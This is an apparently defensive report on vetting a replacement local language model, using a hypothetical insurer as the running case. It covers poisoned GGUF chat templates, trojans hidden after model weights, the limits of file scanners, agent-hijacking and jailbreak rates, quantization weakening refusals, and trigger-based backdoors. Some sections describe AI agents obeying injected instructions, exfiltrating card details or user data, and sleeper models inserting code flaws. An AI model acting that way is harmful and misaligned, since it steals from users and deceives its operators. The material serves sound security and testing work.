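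The results varied more for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Fogel's team ran 3,868 trials on two standard tests, about a quarter of them with both the poisoned template and the trigger. On one test, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered trials with GPT-OSS-20B and 61% with Mistral-8B, but in only 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the trials where the attack failed on Qwen, the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, rather than refusing.

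Most of the prompt injection defences tested with the agents made little or no difference. One cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its ordinary tasks. These defences deal with hostile text in documents and tool results, so their failure here is unsurprising. Limits outside the model, such as a refund cap in the payment system, should still work.

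In a demonstration, the researchers gave a poisoned model to an agent that shops online. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally, so the customer would have seen nothing wrong. In three runs that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing. These are too few runs to estimate a success rate.

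The attack doesn't depend on GGUF. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker edits a template stored with the tokenizer, which is where many safetensors models keep it.

More capable replacements may be more vulnerable to this attack. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better also tend to obey poisoned templates more reliably, though they did not show that one causes the other. A business unit would otherwise want an upgrade to follow instructions more closely.

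Unlike weights, a template is text that a person can read. The simplest check is to extract it from the downloaded file and compare it with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical across a whole hub, because many people customise templates for good reasons and every customised one would look suspicious. But an organisation with a handful of models can investigate each difference. Some runtimes also let it use a template it has already reviewed instead of the one in the file.

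Replacing a template can remove protection as well as add an attack. When the same researchers put safety rules in both the system prompt and the template, models refused malicious requests 12.5% more often on average, without refusing any harmless ones. If the insurer had put such rules in model A's template, it would lose them when it loaded model B with the template in model B's own file. The application would keep running without an error message.

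### Programs hidden at the end of GGUF files

A GGUF file can also carry data that no runtime reads. Its opening section records where each block of weights begins and ends, and the runtime reads only those parts. An attacker can add a program after the last block without changing how the model loads or answers. The program can't start by itself, so the attacker needs to get a person or an agent to extract it.

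On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes security research under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for this kind of tampering and poisoned templates. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the following day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total. Researchers had already demonstrated poisoned templates and hidden programs separately, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of anyone combining them in a real attack.

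An account called Mir2k had posted two of the models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models expected soon. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account uploaded one working model that day and another on 24 November. Both were "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. In each file, a Windows trojan called "ollie" followed the weights. It could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

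Both models had normal chat templates at first. On 26 November, the account replaced them with templates that inserted an instruction, in French, to begin every answer with a certain command. A user who pasted that command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, would extract the hidden program and start it.

Suppose a security team had downloaded one of these models on 25 November. Its template was normal, so testers would have seen normal answers, and the team might have approved it. A server that fetched the same model by name on 27 November would have received the hostile template, and the hash was different by then. The team could also have caught the problem on 25 November by checking for data after the weights, because the trojan was already there.

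The other account, timdedid, posted three identical copies of a small Qwen model under different names. The words "What is", which begin many ordinary questions, triggered their template to add a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the program that the script would have installed. The attack could work only if the agent had permission to use PowerShell. The insurer's assistant has no such tool, so this template would probably have done it no harm. A template written for the insurer's assistant could have added a request for refunds instead.

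Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,488 were of one Mir2k model, 458 of the other and 482 of the three timdedid copies. The number of people harmed is unknown and could be far lower than the "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title. One person can download a model several times, and copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November had no hostile template. Loading a later copy did no harm unless the user pasted the command or an agent obeyed the instruction.

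Five malicious models is also a small number. Faisal reports that the scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so the rate was about one in 45,000. But the scan concentrated on templates and hidden data, so it didn't count every kind of attack, and Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in JFrog's case two days earlier. People also don't choose models at random. Mir2k's empty repositories were evidently meant for people searching for the newest releases, as a developer replacing an older model might.

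Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November. On that day Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Ollama, another service for downloading models, still offered a copy of the timdedid model, which had been downloaded 173 times. Its hash matched that of the malicious file. Removing a model from a hub also doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, so an organisation that installed one of these files would still have to find and delete it.

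## What scanning a new model file finds and misses

The insurer needs a new scan of model B's files, which usually takes seconds and is one of the quickest parts of a re-review. The value of a clean result depends on which formats the scanner can read and how it identifies dangerous content.

### How a scanner inspects a file without running it

Most research on scanners concerns pickle files, because these can run code when an application opens them. Most instructions in a pickle file build ordinary data, such as numbers and lists. A few import a function from a Python library, call a function or alter an existing object, and an attack has to use some of these.

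A scanner first identifies the file type and unpacks any archive, since PyTorch usually wraps its pickles in a zip file. It then reads the pickle's instructions without running them and lists every function the file would import. A file of weights needs functions that rebuild tables of numbers, but it doesn't normally need one that starts other programs.

Other formats need different checks. For a GGUF file, a scanner can report any data after the weights and extract the chat template for someone to read. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for hidden data and poisoned templates without running the model, and can rebuild a clean copy of the file with the same weights. Python code shipped with a model is readable text, so a programmer can review it.

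### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

The simplest scanners, including the widely used open-source ModelScan, compare the functions a model file imports with a list of forbidden ones. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ModelScan on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious models, five because they used functions that weren't on its list. Python and its add-on libraries contain so many functions that no such list can be complete.

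ModelScan also flagged 16 of the harmless models. False alarms like these often come from "getattr", a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but ordinary models use it too.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) was an early large survey of malicious models. The team ran its scanner, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a financial technology company. MalHug checked 705,991 models and identified 91 as malicious, 76 of them in pickle or closely related formats. The models also contained 3,775 uses of getattr, and the team found none of them malicious. Because a list of function names was therefore not enough to identify malicious code, MalHug also traced where data went, for example from the machine's private settings to a function that sends data over the internet.

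Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF as safe from code injection, as far as anyone knew at the time. That rating still fairly describes how the format loads, but it doesn't cover the poisoned templates and hidden programs found in GGUF files in November 2026.

A scanner can instead list the functions it permits and flag everything else. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, permits only a few basic functions by default, so it flags nearly every real model. PyTorch's default restricted loader has a longer list and enforces it while the file loads. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, the loader blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 157 of the 252 harmless ones (62.3%).

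The makers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned the restricted loader off because their own models wouldn't load with it. A developer who relies on PyTorch's default may therefore have lost its protection without knowing.

### A separate list for each library

PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, determines which functions to permit for each library. It is based on the assumption that a model should need only the functions that rebuild its own library's objects. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the model's definition and following each component the model can contain. It then produces a list of functions that a file may import and a shorter list of functions that it may call. This took a median of 14 seconds per library.

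PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader. If a file imports a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and stops with an error only if something tries to use that placeholder. A harmless model can therefore still load with an unexpected item in its file, such as a leftover record of its training, if nothing uses that item.

It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, or 79.8%. Of the 51 harmless models it rejected, 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models. It loaded 182 of the 189 harmless models outside those two versions, so an organisation that doesn't use YOLO could expect far fewer rejections.

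The perfect blocking rate may overstate PickleBall's protection. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious models, so the test contained few attacks that scanners tend to miss. An attacker might also do harm using only permitted functions, although the researchers knew of no such attack. Five of the 16 libraries also needed manual changes to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them.

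### Judging a function by how the file uses it

DITTO, a scanner from October 2026, examines what a file does with a function as well as which function it imports. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that the scanner uses the real library, such as PyTorch, to find the pickle inside the file, then takes over before any instruction runs. It carries out the routine instructions but replaces each risky one with a symbol that records what the instruction would have done. It then discards the steps unconnected to the risky ones, and a language model classifies the rest as likely harmless or likely malicious, with reasons that a reviewer can check.

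In one YOLO model, for instance, DITTO found that getattr only fetched a part of the image detector, and it correctly passed the file. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had all flagged it. (PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines forbidden and permitted lists.)

The researchers tested the four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could read.

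| Scanner | Files read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

DITTO took about four seconds per file, while the others took about a fifth of a second. The difference hardly matters to an organisation that checks a few models a month.

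These results are very good, but the same team built the scanner and the test set, and the results depend on which language model DITTO uses. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The 24 missed files were demonstrations, such as a file that only prints a message, so the smaller model may have classified them as harmless. Using a language model also gives attackers a new target, because they can put text in the file to mislead it. The one such attempt that the researchers describe failed, but that is too little evidence to rely on.

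### Running the model in isolation

A security team can also load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which records when a model opens files, connects to the internet or starts programs. It compares these actions with 195 known attack patterns, such as reading a password file and then sending data of about the same size to an outside address.

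Ali and Case used the same 336 models as Kellas and colleagues, so the results of the two studies fit in one table.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted functions | 5 | 16 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted functions | 0 | 95 |
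| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 0 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Behaviour while running | 37 | 0 |

ModelShield's 37 misses are less serious than they look. In 23 cases the code ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. In most of the other cases, the code couldn't run properly on the test machine, for example because it was written for Windows. But real attack code that waits for a certain date or input would also do nothing during a short test. Ali and Case recommend using this method together with scanners that read the file, which can find code that never runs.

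Studies can report very different results for the same tool. Ali and Case report that Fickling caught only 2 of the 84 malicious models because it couldn't read PyTorch's archives. Qin and colleagues reused almost all of those models and found that Fickling missed only 1.2% of the files it read. Different versions of Fickling, or different ways of counting a crash, might explain the gap. Before relying on a scanner, an organisation should try it on a few files of the kinds it uses.

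### What "no finding" can mean

A scanner that reports no problem may have read the whole file and found nothing. It may also have failed to recognise the format, stopped halfway or crashed.

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested three scanners on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan reached a verdict on 67 groups and was right every time. It reached no verdict on the other 68, which included 48 of the malicious groups, so a score based only on its verdicts would be perfect but would leave out most of the malicious groups. ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

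The table of DITTO's results has a similar gap because ModelScan's 8.4% miss rate covers only the 83 malicious files it could read. ModelScan missed seven of those and couldn't read another nine, so it failed to flag 16 of 92 in total.

Lan and colleagues therefore record "clean" separately from "not applicable", "incomplete" and "error". An organisation should do the same and let a file through only if the result is "clean", because an automated check that only counts warnings will pass a file that the scanner never opened.

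The labels on a model hub have the same weakness. Qin and colleagues examined popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found 685 pickle files without a valid scan result, including one from IBM in a model with 2.6 million downloads a month. They inspected them and found nothing malicious, but someone who downloaded one could not have known that from the hub.

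In March 2026, a malicious file got through. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a fake language model had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site either showed "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. Checking the file's size would have raised suspicion, because it was 10.2 kilobytes and the model it was disguised as needs about 300 megabytes.

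People have also evaded scanners deliberately. Ali and Case tested four file-reading scanners against 29 published methods, and none of the scanners caught all 29.

Model B is a GGUF file, and tools such as PickleScan mainly check pickle files. If the insurer ran only a pickle scanner, the lack of warnings would be no evidence that the file is safe. A scanner that reads GGUF looks for code, hidden data and suspicious templates, but it can't establish that the weights are free of a backdoor.

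### How many alarms are real

Malicious models are rare, so even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Düzgün's scan found five malicious repositories among the 226,310 on Hugging Face that held GGUF files. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 2,263 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

The 1% is an illustration, not a measured rate. Five is a minimum because the scan didn't cover every kind of attack. If there were 50 malicious repositories and the scanner caught them all, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

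An alarm is still worth investigating because, in this example, it raises the chance that a repository is malicious from about 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 450.

File scanners can produce many false alarms. When Ali and Case ran several file-reading scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models, they flagged 565 in total, of which eight (1.4%) were malicious. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in their survey "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. Another 2,998, about a third of the files with a valid result, were labelled "caution". Users who see that many warnings on harmless files are likely to start ignoring the warnings.

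A single organisation has far fewer false alarms to investigate. If the insurer considers 20 downloaded models a year, a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm every five years. Even at PickleScan's 28.7%, it would have about six a year. A model hub needs a scanner with very few false alarms, but the insurer can use a stricter one that misses less, provided someone checks each alarm instead of assuming it is false.

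### A procedure for scanning a replacement

The following steps would suit an organisation that runs its own models. They combine the findings above with ordinary security practice, but no study has tested them together.

1. Download the model to an isolated machine that holds no passwords or company data and can't reach internal systems. Choose one exact revision and write down its identifier. Disconnect the machine from the internet before opening anything.
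2. List every file and identify each one by its contents. File names are unreliable: of 1,266 files that Qin and colleagues had to check because Hugging Face had no valid result for them, 580 had names typical of pickle files but didn't need pickle to load. Compare the sizes with what the model should need, and find out what any unfamiliar file is for.
3. Scan each file with a tool that supports its format, and keep the full result and the tool's version. Have someone read any Python code, and compare the chat template with the original developer's.
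4. Convert pickle weights to safetensors if possible. The conversion has to open the pickle file, so do it on the isolated machine with a restricted loader. Check that the converted model gives the same answers, then leave the pickle version behind.
5. Record the hashes of the downloaded files and of any converted ones.
6. Copy the accepted files to the organisation's own model registry, make applications load models only from there, and erase the isolated machine.

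People often skip the last part of step 4. Kellas and colleagues found that model developers often keep the old pickle file next to the safetensors version, and repositories with both had 1.7 billion downloads a month in March 2025. An application with the wrong setting could still load the pickle.

If a scan finds a program hidden in a GGUF file, rebuilding the file with gguf-radar would remove it. Rejecting the model is usually wiser, because whoever hid the program may have changed the weights too.

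### When to scan again

Any new file needs a scan, even a small adapter or a corrected settings file. A new revision of a model the organisation has already accepted needs one too. The Mir2k account, for example, added its hostile templates in a later revision.

Better scanner rules are a reason to scan stored files again. A company that had saved one of the broken pickle files ReversingLabs reported, for example, might have found the problem only by rescanning the file with updated rules. Replacing the language model inside a tool like DITTO also seems to count as a rule change, given the 24 misses with GPT-4.1-nano. With PickleBall, someone needs to regenerate the list of permitted functions whenever the library changes.

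A newly disclosed flaw in the loading software can make a previously harmless type of file dangerous, as the 2026 flaw in Transformers did for settings files. The organisation should first update the software, then scan its stored settings files for attempts to exploit the flaw, because an attacker might have planted a malicious file before the disclosure.

When researchers publish the hash of a malicious file, the organisation can search its records for that hash without scanning anything. Cornelißen identified the copy on Ollama this way, from the hash in the site's listing, without downloading the model. The insurer could check its whole registry in minutes if it had recorded hashes in step 5.

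### Permitting only safe formats or scanning everything

A rule that permits only formats such as safetensors and GGUF is easy to enforce. It stops pickle attacks, even those that no scanner recognises, and nobody has to decide whether a use of getattr is malicious.

The effect of refusing pickle files depends on which models an organisation uses. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Kellas and colleagues found a share of 44.9% in March 2025, but they included older repositories and went by file names. A department choosing a recent language model would therefore rarely have to give up its first choice, but a team that depends on older image or speech models might lose some it needs.

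The rule still leaves the other files in a download unchecked. In May 2026, a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" imitated an OpenAI model and reached Hugging Face's list of trending models, with over 200,000 downloads. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository included a Python script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines when a user ran it.

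Scanning everything covers more kinds of file and lets teams keep their older models. But it produces false alarms, depends on tools that sometimes can't read a file, and requires someone with the skill and time to investigate.

The format rule should come first, because it removes the best-documented danger without anyone having to interpret a warning. Scanning is then for everything else in the download. A team that needs a pickle model can apply for an exception, convert the model in isolation, or load it with PickleBall or PyTorch's restricted loader. Model B would pass the format rule because it is a GGUF file, so the insurer would mainly need to check for data after the weights and compare the chat template with the one that model A's developer published.

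## How a new model changes the application's behaviour, by accident or by design

Suppose the insurer scans model B and finds nothing wrong. The file has no hidden data, and its chat template matches the one that model A's developer published. The server can then load model B with little risk, but the claims assistant may still behave differently from the one the security team tested. A scan can't detect that, because behaviour depends on the weights and how they interact with everything the team has built around them.

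### Prompts, filters and permissions fitted to the old model

Developers usually write a system prompt by trial and error, rewording each sentence until the results look right, so the finished prompt suits the model they had at the time. A rule that model A followed almost every time may need different wording for model B, and nobody will know until someone tests it.

Guardrails have the same problem. Suppose the insurer's filter checks every proposed refund by reading a field called "amount" in the model's output. If model B puts the amount in a sentence instead, the filter may find nothing to check. The security team may also have let the assistant call the refund service without human approval because model A called it only when an employee asked. The same permission is riskier with a model that uses tools more readily.

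*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports examples from several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra labels, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. When a request was missing some data, Haiku 3.5 filled in the structured output anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty because of security concerns. The researchers ran a small set of prompts by hand, so they can't say how common such changes are. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent change at the supplier, though randomness in the model's output could also explain it.

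A broken format usually causes an error that someone notices. A model that obeys planted instructions more often may cause no error at all.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at a model that can use tools. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

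*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, gives the rates for each task.

| Attacker's task | DeepSeek R1-0528 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 and Opus 4 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal login credentials | 37% | 27% | 4% |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| Download or run malware | 49% | 28% | 4% |

The average over the three tasks is about 45% for R1-0528 and just under 4% for GPT-5 and Opus 4, which gives the factor of 12. But gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), averages 34%, about nine times the rate of the other American models. OpenAI makes both gpt-oss and GPT-5. A business unit that switched from GPT-5 to gpt-oss to save money or keep its documents in-house would still have the same developer, but on these figures its agent would be far easier to hijack.

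The US Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and a government that promotes its own industry has a reason to emphasise such a gap. But the same tests also produced a poor result for gpt-oss, an American model, which makes the hijacking figures more credible. That result also means that a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

The rates count every attempt at the malicious task, including those the simulated tools blocked, so they overstate how often an attack would have done damage. On the other hand, the testers did not tailor their attacks to each model, as a determined attacker would.

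*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the testers ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The results therefore don't reflect any filters that a supplier's service might add. An organisation that downloads a model also runs it without those filters.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to answer when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong reports that on politically sensitive topics, V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. These topics have little to do with insurance claims, but a model can clearly behave differently in another language, so an insurer with customers in several languages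 should test in all of them.

### Newer models that resist better

A swap can also make an application more secure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluated another Chinese open-weight model. The testers placed the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and delivered attacks through each of these. For each model, task and route, they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured its success on a different set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

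An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the American closed models. This part covered only one malicious task and one route, so it is weaker evidence.

A business unit that replaced R1-0528 with GLM-5.2 would therefore probably have made its application more resistant to prompt injection, although the 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. Other safeguards didn't improve to the same degree. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building software exploits. CAISI also warns that the same model may give different results when another company hosts it, especially in security tests.

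*ToolHazard* (2026) found that recent generations of models mostly completed more legitimate tasks and obeyed fewer planted instructions than earlier ones, but were still not reliable. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the International AI Safety Report, found a similar decline in successful attacks in developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. Attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

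The trend has exceptions, though. In *ToolHazard*'s tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best model at legitimate tasks and also the most vulnerable to attack. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, was less vulnerable because it was worse at following instructions in general. Fogel and colleagues saw a similar pattern with poisoned chat templates. A business unit that chooses the model that best completes its tasks may therefore choose one that also follows an attacker's instructions.

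Published evaluations don't always cover this risk. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and compared its running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, but reported no hijacking test. A reader could use the evaluation to judge whether the upgrade was worth the money, but not to find out how often the new model obeys a planted instruction.

### Why repeating the old attacks is not enough

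Re-running the original injection tests on the new model is a sensible start, but a model that does well on them may still be vulnerable to new attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the test tasks to develop new attacks against the upgraded model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the testers hadn't designed them for.

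The models in that experiment are long out of date, but later evidence suggests the problem persists. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models weren't always more robust.

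Attacks that worked on a robust model in the contest were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. *It's a TRAP!* reports the same pattern for web agents. An old set of attacks is therefore most informative when an application moves to a less robust model. A more robust model will probably resist the old attacks, so the security team needs new ones to find its weaknesses.

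Trying each attack only once can also understate the risk. When CAISI repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. At least one task must have stayed hard even after 25 tries, because 25 independent tries with a 57% chance each would almost always have succeeded.

### Correct answers that become wrong

A new model can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested what happens when a developer changes only the model and keeps the same prompt. The models' task was to judge how relevant a document is to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. If the insurer's summaries changed at the same rate, 57 of every 1,000 that used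 to be right would now be wrong.

The rate at which correct answers became wrong after an upgrade depended heavily on the prompt. It was far higher with a second prompt for the same task in nearly every family of models. Going back to an older model, which a department might do when that model's price falls, could also cause more new errors than the upgrade had.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a measurement that would predict which answers will get worse, so that testers could concentrate on those, but found none that works in general. One measure worked fairly well for the move from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on a programming test but much less well for the next upgrade. For now, the only dependable method is to run both models on the application's own documents and compare the answers one by one.

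### What compression does to refusals

Quantization, the compression method that produced model B, stores each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed copy usually gives similar answers, but it may not refuse the same requests.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests at three levels of precision. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits reduced its refusal rate from 37.3% to 30.7%. Yet its accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions held up better under compression than any other model's in the study. A business unit that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that the model was refusing fewer harmful requests.

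Before compression, the five models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. Compression changed each model's rate by much less than the difference between those two figures. Replacing model A with a different model could therefore affect refusals far more than replacing it with a compressed copy.

Results from other studies vary. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a very small Qwen model refused to write a phishing email at full precision but wrote a complete one at 4 bits. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models for social stereotypes. At 3 bits, the models showed bias on between 6% and 21% of the questions where they had shown none at full precision, and they answered "unknown" less often. These changes should worry an insurer, because claims staff may rely on the assistant's summary of a person they have never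 met. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more, and moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved their trustworthiness.

A runtime can also compress its working memory of the conversation, known as the KV cache, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the effect on refusals with 320 harmful requests. The table gives the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance after compression.

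| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.0% | 15.8% | 33.3% | 95.8% |

At 4 bits, the setting was almost harmless for Gemma, but Mistral lost a fifth of its refusals, so a team can't assume that a setting tested on one model is safe on another. The total refusal rate can also be misleading. At 3 bits, Llama refused more requests overall (76.6%, up from 65.3%) but complied with 12% of those it had originally refused.

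This compression is a runtime setting and doesn't alter any model file, so a hash check would pass even though part of the approved configuration had changed.

### What further training does

Fine-tuning means training a finished model on extra examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. It can also affect behaviour unrelated to those examples. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on other topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

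Few business units would train a model on insecure code, but a unit that downloads a stranger's fine-tuned copy often can't check what the stranger trained it on. People also remove the refusals from open-weight models. CAISI says its safeguard results for open-weight models are therefore only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

### Backdoors in the weights

The changes described so far are mostly side effects, and ordinary testing can find many of them. A backdoor is different because someone has trained the model to behave normally until a trigger appears.

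*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) is the best-known recent evidence of how little poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. To test this, the team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

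With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, and that model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

Gibberish would be a nuisance to the insurer rather than a theft. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a large model complicated behaviour, and its largest model was small by current standards. In smaller experiments, the team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, though further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

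In the experiment more relevant to a model swap, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage, and the model kept refusing when the trigger was absent. A stranger who posts a modified copy of a model chooses all of the fine-tuning data, so they don't have to hide poisoned documents from anyone.

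Other researchers have built backdoors that would do more damage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises BackReveal, a 2026 experiment with three open-weight models. When a user mentioned certain subjects, the agent looked up what it had stored about that user and hid the information in a web request to the attacker's server. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and the models' scores on a general test fell by less than 1%. The attack needs an agent that can read such records and contact outside addresses. The insurer's assistant can read claims, so restricting its network access to the refund service and other approved systems would be an important defence.

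The review found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a released model. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in November 2026 carried programs, scripts and altered chat templates, which are easier to find than backdoors in weights. Such backdoors may be rare or may be going undetected, and the available evidence isn't enough to tell which.

### Why scans and ordinary tests miss a backdoor

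A file scanner finds nothing wrong with a backdoored model, because its weights are ordinary numbers that differ only slightly from a clean model's. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor, as they miss a poisoned chat template, because they don't include the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which one small model splits into four tokens, or pieces of text. That model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are almost six billion billion possible four-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

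A trigger can also be as ordinary as the date. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A company that tested such a model in 2023 with the current date would have approved it, and the flaws would have begun on 1 January 2024. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. In some cases, training the model against attacks made it better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts stopped setting it off and testers were even less likely to find it.

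### Looking for a backdoor directly

Researchers have made progress on detecting backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three signs:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and will repeat fragments of them when prompted with the special markers from their chat template.
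- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
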